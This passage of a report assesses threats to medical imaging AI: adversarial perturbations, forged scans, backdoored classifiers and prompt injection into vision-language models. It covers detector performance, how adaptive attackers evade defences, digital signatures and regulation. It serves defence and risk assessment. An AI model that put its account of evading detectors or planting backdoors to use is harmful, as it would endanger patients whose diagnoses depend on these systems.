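| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

Every defence helped, but none was best for all three types of image. Joel and colleagues suggest that using both defences may be safer than using either alone, but in their results the combination performed best only for CT, and by less than two percentage points.

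Because these test sets mix altered and unaltered images, the table doesn't show how much adversarial training reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking. A hospital would need that number to use the break-even formula of Raff and colleagues, under which a robust model is worth using only if attacks are common or very harmful.

### Software that looks for tampering

A detector avoids this loss of accuracy because it leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. Joel and colleagues tested five detectors. When the attack was strong, the best one correctly classified 100% of CT images, 100% of mammograms and 90.0% of MRI scans as altered or unaltered. The weakest correctly classified only 67.1% of mammograms.

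These percentages combine two kinds of error. If half the scans in a test set are altered, a detector that scores 90% might catch every altered scan but flag a fifth of the normal ones, or flag no normal scans but miss a fifth of the altered ones. The MRI numbers in the table above fit the second pattern better. The detector seems to have rarely flagged normal scans but missed roughly 28% of the altered ones.

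The detectors also missed the smallest perturbations more often. Joel and colleagues find this less worrying because these perturbations reduce the model's overall accuracy less. But a tiny perturbation may still change the result for a patient whose score is already close to the threshold.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a simpler detector that needs no second network. It adds a little random noise to the scan, runs the diagnostic model again and compares the two scores. Random noise barely changes the score of an unaltered scan, as in the toy calculation earlier. But an adversarial perturbation only works if its pattern stays intact. Noise tends to disrupt that pattern, which moves the score back towards the right answer. The detector repeats this eight times and takes the median.

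The researchers tested the detection method with three networks and four standard attack methods on children's chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. On average it caught 94.8% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the unaltered ones. In the best case it caught 99.8% and wrongly flagged 1.1%, and in the worst it caught 81.7% and wrongly flagged 4.6%.

The false alarms result from the detector's threshold. It flags a scan if noise changes the scan's score by more than two standard deviations of the change seen in unaltered scans. If those changes are normally distributed, about 5% of unaltered scans will exceed the threshold. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but let more attacks through.

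The averages leave out failed attacks and images that the model had misread before the attack. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable if the aim is to prevent harm. But when the researchers counted all 624 chest X-rays for one network, detection fell from about 99% to 86.1%. It rose to 98.0% when they kept only the 429 X-rays on which the model had been closest to the correct answer. That subset excludes the scans near the threshold, which Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska describe as the most susceptible to attack.

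A hospital can also track the AI's scores across all patients, which requires no extra model. Like monitoring the cancer detection rate, this would miss an attack on a few patients, but it could reveal a broad attack or a backdoor that affects many. If a product normally flags 100 of 1,000 X-rays a week, give or take ten, staff would probably notice if an attacker suppressed 30 findings in one week.

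### Attackers who know about the defence

None of the attacks in these tests was designed to evade the detector. Levy and colleagues found in 2022 that an attacker who knew about a defence and adapted to it could evade each of the five leading medical-imaging defences they examined.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim in their conclusion that nobody can craft such an adaptive attack against their detector. Elsewhere they say only that evading it is as hard as making a perturbation that survives noise, without establishing how hard that is. They don't report trying to evade it themselves. The 2022 result is a good reason not to accept their claim until someone who knows exactly how the detector works has seriously tried to evade it, though it doesn't refute the claim, because the detector didn't exist yet.

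They also concede that the detector would work less well on patches that cover part of the image, but argue that people would easily see them in a radiological image. That is true if somebody looks at the image, but a patch could still mislead a product that files reports on its own.

Detectors may still be worth having. To adapt to a detector, an attacker has to know that the hospital uses one, and many outsiders know very little about a hospital's software. A detector could also stop someone who reuses a published attack. But it shouldn't count as proof that a product is safe to use without a radiologist. Joel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own defences and called for clinicians to supervise these models closely.

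### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of altered scans and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones, which is below the 2026 detector's average false-alarm rate. If a hospital used it on 100,000 scans, ten of them altered, it would flag about 1,000 normal scans and nine or ten altered ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
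|---|---|---|
| 10 altered scans | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 |
| 99,990 normal scans | about 1,000 | about 98,990 |

Let $a$ be the share of scans that are altered, $s$ the share of altered scans that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of normal scans that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are genuine is

$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a + f(1-a)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0094$$

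So only about one alarm in 106 is genuine. With the 2026 detector's average rates, it would be about one in 317. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one normal scan in 10,500. To show with 95% confidence that a detector meets this limit, researchers would need to test it on about 32,000 normal scans, even if it raised no false alarms. That is far more than the 624 X-rays in the test described above.

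How much false alarms matter depends on what the hospital does after each one. A thousand alarms a year is about three a day, which a large department could handle. If the hospital's AI clears normal scans by itself, each alarm could send the scan to a radiologist. Radiologists would then read an extra 1% of scans, and would have a good chance of seeing a tumour that a perturbation had hidden from the software. A detector therefore makes most sense when the AI reads scans autonomously, because a false alarm adds little work and a missed attack could do the most harm.

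A detector makes less sense where a radiologist already reads every scan. Looking at the scan again won't settle whether an alarm is correct, because a perturbation is usually invisible. After a few hundred false alarms, staff may stop taking alarms seriously.

Forged scans are even harder to catch, because a radiologist who checks the alarm may also believe the forgery. Mirsky and colleagues note that tools for detecting fake photographs are hard to apply to CT and MRI scans. Some rely on traces of compression, but hospitals usually don't compress their scans. CT and MRI scanners also produce different noise from ordinary cameras, and developers had tested the tools on flat pictures rather than three-dimensional scans.

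To be certain whether a detector's alarm is correct, a hospital needs proof of what the scanner originally recorded. If it has that proof for every scan, it has little need for the detector.

### How a signature exposes a change

A digital signature can provide this proof. When the scanner saves a scan, it calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. It then uses a secret key to turn the fingerprint into a signature and stores the signature in the DICOM file. Any program that opens the file can recalculate the fingerprint and use the matching public key to check it against the signature. An intruder who alters the scan can calculate a new fingerprint but can't sign it without the scanner's secret key.

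A signature detects a perturbation, an added tumour and a hidden instruction equally well, because the check doesn't depend on what the change looks like. It also avoids the base-rate problem, because an intact file always passes. With a 256-bit fingerprint, the chance that an altered file's fingerprint happens to match the original's is about 1 in $10^{77}$.

A hospital would still get some alarms about harmless changes, such as when a program compresses the image or a clerk corrects a misspelt name in a field that the signature covers. The hospital could keep the signed original and have the program or person that makes the change sign the new version. Staff would then know who had changed the scan and could compare the two versions.

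Mirsky and colleagues thought the best way to detect their forged CT scans was to have the scanner digitally sign each scan. DICOM already supported signatures, and some PACS suppliers offered them, but in 2019 the researchers hadn't seen a PACS in which anyone used them. That observation was informal and is now seven years old, so signatures may be more common today. In 2022, Levy and colleagues were still urging hospitals to turn them on.

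Mirsky and colleagues advise administrators who turn on digital signatures to also check that the certificates (the files that show whose key made a signature) are valid and that the radiologists' viewing software verifies the signatures. The AI product has to verify them too, or it will keep reading altered scans that the viewer would reject.

Another option is a watermark, a faint signal hidden in the image. Tampering disturbs the signal, which can show where the image was changed. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical product that used one, perhaps because watermarks add noise that could interfere with diagnosis.

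### What a valid signature doesn't prove

A valid signature shows only that nobody has changed a file since the scanner signed it. If an intruder controls the scanner, it will sign altered images too. An intruder who steals the secret key can sign forgeries on another computer. But signing would expose changes made by a device planted between the scanner and the archive. Mirsky's testers reached that kind of position in a hospital in 2019.

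A valid signature also can't show that an image fairly represents the patient's condition. The Wisconsin dentist who drilled into healthy teeth and X-rayed the damage would have had a valid signature on every image. So would a clinic that photographs a mole from an angle chosen to mislead an insurer's software.

Poisoned training data can also pass the check. An insider could label a signed scan "healthy" when it shows cancer, and the signature would not verify the label. A developer could have radiologists sign the labels, which would show who was responsible but not whether they were honest. Signatures do help against an outsider who alters a training set after the developer has collected it.

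The easiest way around signatures may be to remove them. If a hospital accepts unsigned scans, an intruder can replace a scan's pixels and delete its signature. But a hospital can't reject all unsigned scans while some of its scanners can't sign, and scanners last seven to ten years on average, according to a trade-magazine feature (Hardner, 2026). Until those scanners are replaced, the hospital could keep a list of the ones that do sign and reject unsigned scans only from them.

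Signing the scan also does not protect the AI's results on their way back to PACS, so the AI product would have to sign them separately.

### Encryption, access rights and logs

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) distinguishes data in transit, at rest and in use. Hospitals can encrypt scans on the network and in the archive, but a program has to decrypt a scan to display or analyse it. Encryption therefore stops an intruder who taps the network or copies the archive's disks, but not one who has taken over a radiologist's account.

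Researchers at the University of East Anglia have developed a method that encrypts each image separately, so that a stolen scan stays unreadable. The university's *How chaos theory could turn every NHS scan into its own fortress* says that the method takes two to four seconds per image and that the team is preparing trials with the NHS. If "image" means one slice, a 500-slice CT scan would take 17 to 33 minutes unless the computer processed many slices at once.

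The university cites the 2024 ransomware attack on London's pathology services as a reason to encrypt images. Encryption would protect patients' privacy in such an attack, but it wouldn't keep the hospital running, because criminals can lock files that are already encrypted. It would also make it harder to alter a chosen patient's scan, because an intruder couldn't read the image, but hospitals can already use the encrypted connections that DICOM supports for that purpose.

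Access rights matter more for silent alteration. Many people in a hospital need to look at scans, but very few need to change the pixels. An AI product, for example, needs to read scans and add its results, but it shouldn't be able to overwrite the originals. Eichelberg and colleagues recommend the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the rights they need. They acknowledge that PACS have historically been weak at this. Until 2004, DICOM had no way for a workstation to send the archive the identity of the user requesting an image.

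Audit logs record who opened or changed a file. They can deter employees from tampering and help investigators find every scan an intruder touched, but they don't block anything. A log is less useful if the intruder used a stolen password, because it will show the wrong name. The log also has to be stored on a system the intruder can't edit.

Eichelberg and colleagues also pass on advice to back up data at least once a day. Backups let a hospital restore its archive after a ransomware attack and compare suspicious scans with older copies. They can't help if someone alters a scan before its first backup. An attacker trying to mislead an AI product that returns results within minutes would have to alter the scan that early.

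### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

In the United States, Congress added cybersecurity requirements for networked medical devices to federal law in December 2022, as Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) explains. The provision, Section 524B, applies to applications that manufacturers have submitted since 29 March 2023. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a manufacturer must show "reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure" before it can sell the device. The definition of a covered device is broad enough that most imaging AI connected to a hospital's network should fall under it. Older products are exempt unless they need a new application.

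The FDA explains what it expects in a guidance document. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025) replaced a version from September 2023, and FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) replaced the 2025 version in February 2026. The latest revision aligned it with new rules on manufacturers' quality systems, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists.

Section 524B doesn't mention adversarial examples, and the guidance only makes recommendations, so neither requires every maker of imaging AI to test its model against them. An FDA reviewer could still ask about such attacks in a particular case.

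American radiologists have their own guidelines in *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats*, a white paper by Chen, Desjardins and colleagues that the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) published jointly in 2025. AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity* reports that the white paper is meant to replace guidance from 2019 and describes how to restore normal work after a cyberattack. The white paper also recommends regular drills in which staff practise working without their computers, according to Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine*. Such drills prepare a department well for ransomware but do little against an altered scan, because the computers keep working and nobody knows that anything is wrong.

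The American College of Radiology (2026) approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, also written with SIIM. It recommends that practices encrypt data, restrict access to AI products, keep auditable logs and monitor each product for gradual changes in performance. It also recommends testing a product on local scans, but it doesn't call for tests with adversarial examples. Both documents are professional advice, so hospitals aren't legally required to follow them.

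Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to mandating adversarial testing. It requires makers of high-risk AI to protect their systems against manipulation, including, where appropriate, data poisoning and adversarial examples. An AI medical device counts as high-risk if an independent body must assess it before sale, as it must for most diagnostic imaging AI.

These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that a new law had moved the date to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices.

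Article 15 doesn't prescribe a particular test, but a manufacturer would find it hard to show that its protection works without attacking its own product. If assessors accept tests like those used on the 2026 detector, with standard attacks that weren't adapted to the defence, a product could pass and still be vulnerable to an attacker who knows how the defence works.

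## How to judge when the threat has become imminent

Hospitals and manufacturers need years to put some defences in place, so they may start too late if they wait for the first confirmed attack. A useful definition of "imminent" has to compare how soon attacks could come with how long defences take to prepare.

### Capability, opportunity and intent

Security analysts usually judge a threat by the attacker's capability (skill and tools), opportunity (a way to reach a weak target) and intent. Nickels (2019) bases her definition of threat intelligence on these three in *The Cycle of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, a set of SANS Institute course slides. According to *Cyber Intelligence Part 5*, a threat exists only if all three are present, and a threat to one organisation may not be a threat to another.

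By this standard, a ransomware gang inside a hospital network has the opportunity to alter scans but usually no intent, because locking files pays better. A clinic that overbills an insurer has the intent and takes its own images, but may not know how to mislead the insurer's software. Chang and colleagues suggest that some patients might also want a false negative to avoid the stigma of a disease, or a false positive to move up a waiting list for surgery. Most patients, however, have no opportunity to alter the image files.

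An attack on medical imaging AI is imminent if somebody already has the capability, opportunity and intent to carry it out, or may acquire whatever is missing before hospitals can put a defence in place. Some of these take longer to acquire than others. A gang can form the intent overnight, while learning to fool an unfamiliar product may take years.

### The timing test

International law has a similar problem with cyberattacks, because a state may use force in advance only against an imminent armed attack. *Evaluating the "Imminence" of a Cyber Attack for Purposes of Anticipatory Self-Defense* (Hayward, 2017) looks for the "last possible window" for acting by studying how cyber weapons are developed and launched. A hospital needs much less proof before it turns on digital signatures, because doing so too early wastes some money, while a state that misjudges imminence could start a war.

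Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World*, put the timing into numbers for quantum computers, which would break much of today's encryption. If they are 10 years away and an organisation needs 11 years to replace its encryption, it is already too late. Data that must stay secret for a long time makes the deadline earlier still. Let $x$ be the number of years the data must stay secret, $y$ the years needed to install the new protection and $z$ the years until the threat arrives. The organisation is safe only if

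$$x + y < z$$

The same test works for signed scans if $x$ is the number of years of signed earlier scans a hospital wants. Radiologists compare new scans with old ones, and a signature added today can't prove that nobody altered a scan last year. A hospital that wants three years of signed earlier scans therefore has to finish installing signatures three years before the threat arrives. If it gets scanners that can sign only when the old ones wear out, installation could take ten years, and it would have to start at least 13 years ahead.

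Other defences take less time. A hospital could probably restrict who may overwrite a scan within months. A manufacturer could add the detector that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska developed to an existing product fairly quickly. But they overstate what such tools can do when they suggest that medicine could then use neural networks "without fear of data falsification". Installing a defence early doesn't meet the deadline if an informed attacker can evade it.

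Nobody knows $z$, so it is more practical to ask how likely the threat is to arrive first. If the chance is $h$ each year, then

$$P(\text{threat arrives first}) = 1-(1-h)^y$$

Suppose $h$ is 5%, an invented figure. A defence that takes one year has a 5% chance of being late, and one that takes ten years has a 40% chance. The same threat can therefore justify demanding signatures in the next scanner contract but not yet justify rushing to deploy a detector.

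### Whether to act early or wait

Finlayson and colleagues considered this choice in 2019, starting with the example of the early internet. Its designers left many problems for users to solve at the ends of the network instead of building solutions into the network. This "procrastination principle" keeps a system simple and flexible, and people who solve a problem later usually know more about it.

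The case for waiting has become stronger in one respect. Finlayson and colleagues warned against locking in the wrong threat model when they wrote about adversarial examples, before hospitals had vision-language models that could follow an instruction hidden in a scan. If regulators had required every product to resist adversarial examples, manufacturers would probably have accepted less accurate models and still had no protection against prompt injection.

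DICOM's history, however, is a reason not to wait. The standard has left encryption optional since 1999, and none of the exposed servers that Yaben and colleagues found was using it. Those servers are probably among the worst protected, so they don't represent all hospitals, but they show how long a problem can last when everyone is allowed to postpone fixing it. Medical computer systems are also hard to update, which makes waiting more harmful than it was on the early internet.

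In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues proposed a middle course for hospitals between strict regulation and doing nothing. Regulators could extend the American rules that already enforce good practice in hospital laboratories to require a fingerprint of each image at the moment of capture. A fingerprint exposes any later change to the image, so the proposal still applies although the threat model has since changed. It makes sense to start early on defences of this kind and to delay those that only work against one type of attack.

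### What maturity scales measure

ATLAS is MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three levels of maturity for the techniques in it:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in research.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** a malicious attacker has used it in a real incident.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the catalogue by these levels to separate emerging threats from mature ones. HCA Healthcare, an American hospital chain, contributed to the project.

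Ordinary software flaws have an older scale, part of the widely used scoring system CVSS. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* lists the scale's current levels as "unreported", "proof-of-concept" (code for the attack is public, but there are no known attempts or ready-made tools) and "attacked". A flaw reaches the top level when someone reports an attempt, even a failed one, or when a toolkit makes attacks easier. An earlier version defined a proof of concept as a demonstration that isn't practical against deployed systems and may need a lot of adjustment by a skilled attacker, which fairly describes most perturbation experiments on medical images.

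Both scales measure evidence of use, and neither estimates how often attacks will happen or how much harm they will do. A CVSS score applies to one flaw, while an ATLAS level applies to a technique in any sector. ATLAS can therefore rate a technique "realized" because of a theft from a tax office, even if nobody has tried it in a hospital. Grosse and colleagues cite earlier reports of real evasion and poisoning attacks in industry, but a radiology department can learn very little from them.

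### How far each kind of attack has got

For hospitals, it is more useful to record the strongest public demonstration in each setting.

| Manipulation | Research model | Commercial product | Working hospital | Malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Cut the accuracy of three classifiers to 0% | None known | None known | None confirmed |
| Forged scan | Added cancers fooled a prize-winning model every time, and radiologists in 99% of readings | None known for a cleared radiology product | Partial: testers got onto one hospital's image network | A dentist allegedly added decay to an X-ray sent to an insurer |
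| Data poisoning | Planted a backdoor in a chest X-ray classifier | None known | None known | None known in medical imaging |
| Prompt injection | Cut an openly available model from 70% to 16% correct on surgical video | General-purpose models missed 57–92% of tumours; no known test on a radiology product | None known | None known in medical imaging |

The chest X-ray backdoor comes from Nwadike and colleagues, who assumed that the attacker controlled training data. Chang and colleagues describe the work in their review. It shows that backdoors work in medical images, but it doesn't confirm that 100 to 500 poisoned scans would be enough for any dataset.

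Some attacks fit more than one row. *CoRPA* (2025) presents a black-box attack that changes the clinical concepts describing a chest X-ray, then generates a matching image. The attack aims to mislead a model, as a perturbation does, but the image is synthetic, like a forged scan.

On MITRE's scale, perturbations and backdoors in medical imaging are "feasible". Prompt injection is closer to "demonstrated", because Clusmann and colleagues attacked models that anyone could buy access to, though in a simulated setting. Forged scans are harder to place, because researchers have shown that a forgery can deceive radiologists and that an intruder can reach a hospital's image network, but a full demonstration would have to combine the two.

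"None known" is weak evidence that an attack would fail. Manufacturers may have run tests that they didn't publish, and Chang and colleagues found only about 10 to 20 publications a year on the security of healthcare AI. Attacks also don't have to pass through the columns in order. The dentist's alleged forgery needed no earlier demonstration in a hospital, because the insurer was the target.

### From an attempt to a patient's care

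Splitting the earlier three-term risk formula into five steps makes it easier to see what each piece of evidence would change. Each probability assumes that the previous steps have succeeded:

$$P = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{access}) \times P(\text{fooled}) \times P(\text{missed}) \times P(\text{care changed})$$

With invented inputs, the yearly probability for one hospital is

$$0.01 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.00015$$

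The table shows the attacks across 6,000 hospitals, roughly the number in the United States. In the last column, the chance that readers miss the error rises from 0.2 to 0.9, as it might if the AI reported scans by itself.

| Step | Probability | Attacks left per year, radiologists read every scan | Attacks left per year, autonomous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone attempts an attack | 0.01 | 60 | 60 |
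| The attacker reaches the scan | 0.3 | 18 | 18 |
| The altered scan fools the model | 0.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Readers miss the error | 0.2 or 0.9 | 1.8 | 8.1 |
| The patient's care changes | 0.5 | 0.9 | about 4 |

The increase from 0.9 to about 4 cases assumes that attackers can fool an autonomous product just as easily. That may be wrong, because such products clear only scans with very low scores. If the chance of fooling the model fell from 0.5 to 0.11, autonomous reading would add no cases. But forged scans could cause as many cases in a cautious hospital. Radiologists who weren't expecting forgeries called 94% of patients healthy when their cancers had been removed from their scans, and using 0.94 in the fourth step also gives about 4 cases a year.

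### Why the result is so uncertain

Small errors in the inputs compound because the inputs are multiplied together. The result falls to one case in about 36 years if every input is really half as large, and rises to 29 cases a year if every input is twice as large.

The number of attempts is the least certain input. In the earlier invented example, the rate of attempts could be as high as 6% per hospital per year if one attack in twenty comes to light. At that rate, the total would be 5.4 cases a year instead of 0.9.

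The 34.6% that Grosse and colleagues found for black-box attacks is close to the 0.3 for access but doesn't confirm it, because it describes what companies in all industries allow, not how often an intruder reaches a hospital's scans in time. The survey also suggests that an average can mislead, since 32.8% of respondents let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs, while 25.1% gave them no access at all. Hospitals may be similarly divided, with most of the risk in the badly protected ones.

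The experiments described earlier do not establish two more inputs, the chance of fooling a cleared product and the chance that a wrong reading changes a patient's treatment.

Taking each input from a different study causes another problem. Suppose half the attempts come from skilled attackers, who reach the scan 50% of the time and, once there, fool the model 90% of the time. The other half come from amateurs, who succeed at each step 10% of the time. The average success rates for the two steps are 30% and 50%, which multiply to 15%. But 23% of attempts get through both steps, because the attackers who reach the scan are mostly the skilled ones.

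### What one shared vendor would change

The estimate of 0.9 cases a year comes from adding up cases across 6,000 separate hospitals. It leaves out an attacker who corrupts a product once and affects every hospital that uses it. One company, Aidoc, says nearly 2,000 hospitals use its products, so a single attack could in principle reach a large share of the total.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone plants a backdoor in a product used by 2,000 hospitals, and that the backdoor changes the care of one patient at each. That adds an average of two cases a year, more than twice the total from the chain. But the cases would come 2,000 at a time, in an average of one year out of 1,000, so a long period without any would provide almost no information about this risk.

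When many hospitals use the same product, an attack that would take too much planning to be worthwhile against one hospital may be worthwhile against 2,000, so the number of attempts can't be estimated hospital by hospital. A shared product also helps defenders, because one hospital that discovers the problem can warn all the others.

### Warning signs

Five observable events would be good reasons to raise the estimate. The last column gives each one's status in October 2026, as far as public evidence shows.

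| Sign | What it would show | Has it appeared? |
|---|---|---|
| A black-box attack works on a cleared product | Outsiders have the capability | Unclear: the published attacks discussed here used research models or general-purpose AI |
| An authorised test succeeds from break-in to wrong report | Access, timing and deception work together in a hospital | Partly: testers reached one hospital's image network in 2019 |
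| Criminals sell tools for altering scans | Attacks need less skill, and sellers expect buyers | Partly: general image generators can forge X-rays, but the criminal market is unclear |
| Hospitals widely adopt autonomous reading | Fewer people can catch a successful attack | Partly: Europe has approved products, but their makers don't say how many hospitals use them this way |
| An official body confirms a malicious case | Someone had the capability, opportunity and intent | No confirmed case is publicly known; one claim about an English hospital trust remains uncorroborated |

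A black-box test on a cleared product would replace the weakest technical assumption in the chain with a measurement. Pal and colleagues recommend testing with realistic generated changes as well as the older pixel attacks, especially where the AI's output directly influences diagnosis, treatment or the order in which scans are read. Testers should also check whether the disease is still visible when the AI changes its answer, since that determines whether a radiologist could catch the error.

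An authorised hospital test would be more informative still, because it would include the time limit and the staff. Security teams already rehearse some attacks on AI this way. Cunningham and Dotter describe exercises that begin with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. A hospital could run a similar exercise with a fictitious patient, so that nobody's care depended on the result. One success would prove that the attack is possible at that hospital, but estimating how often it would work would require tests at many hospitals.

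Tools for sale are a more ambiguous sign of an imminent threat. Finlayson and colleagues wrote that their attack on a mole classifier "could be fairly easily commoditized using modern software". But a seller can advertise a tool that doesn't work on any product hospitals use, so an advertisement is better evidence of demand than of capability. The most serious tools may also be kept private, in which case hospitals would learn of them only after an attack.

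Hospitals can respond quickly to the spread of autonomous reading by sending scans back to radiologists, if they still have enough. If a hospital has cut radiologists because the AI does the work, $y$ becomes the time it takes to hire or train replacements.

A confirmed case would be the clearest sign, but probably the last to appear. If only one attack in twenty is discovered, the first confirmed case would suggest that about 20 have already happened. A hospital could still tighten access rights within months, but if it waited until then to order scanners that sign their images, it might need another ten years to replace all its old ones.
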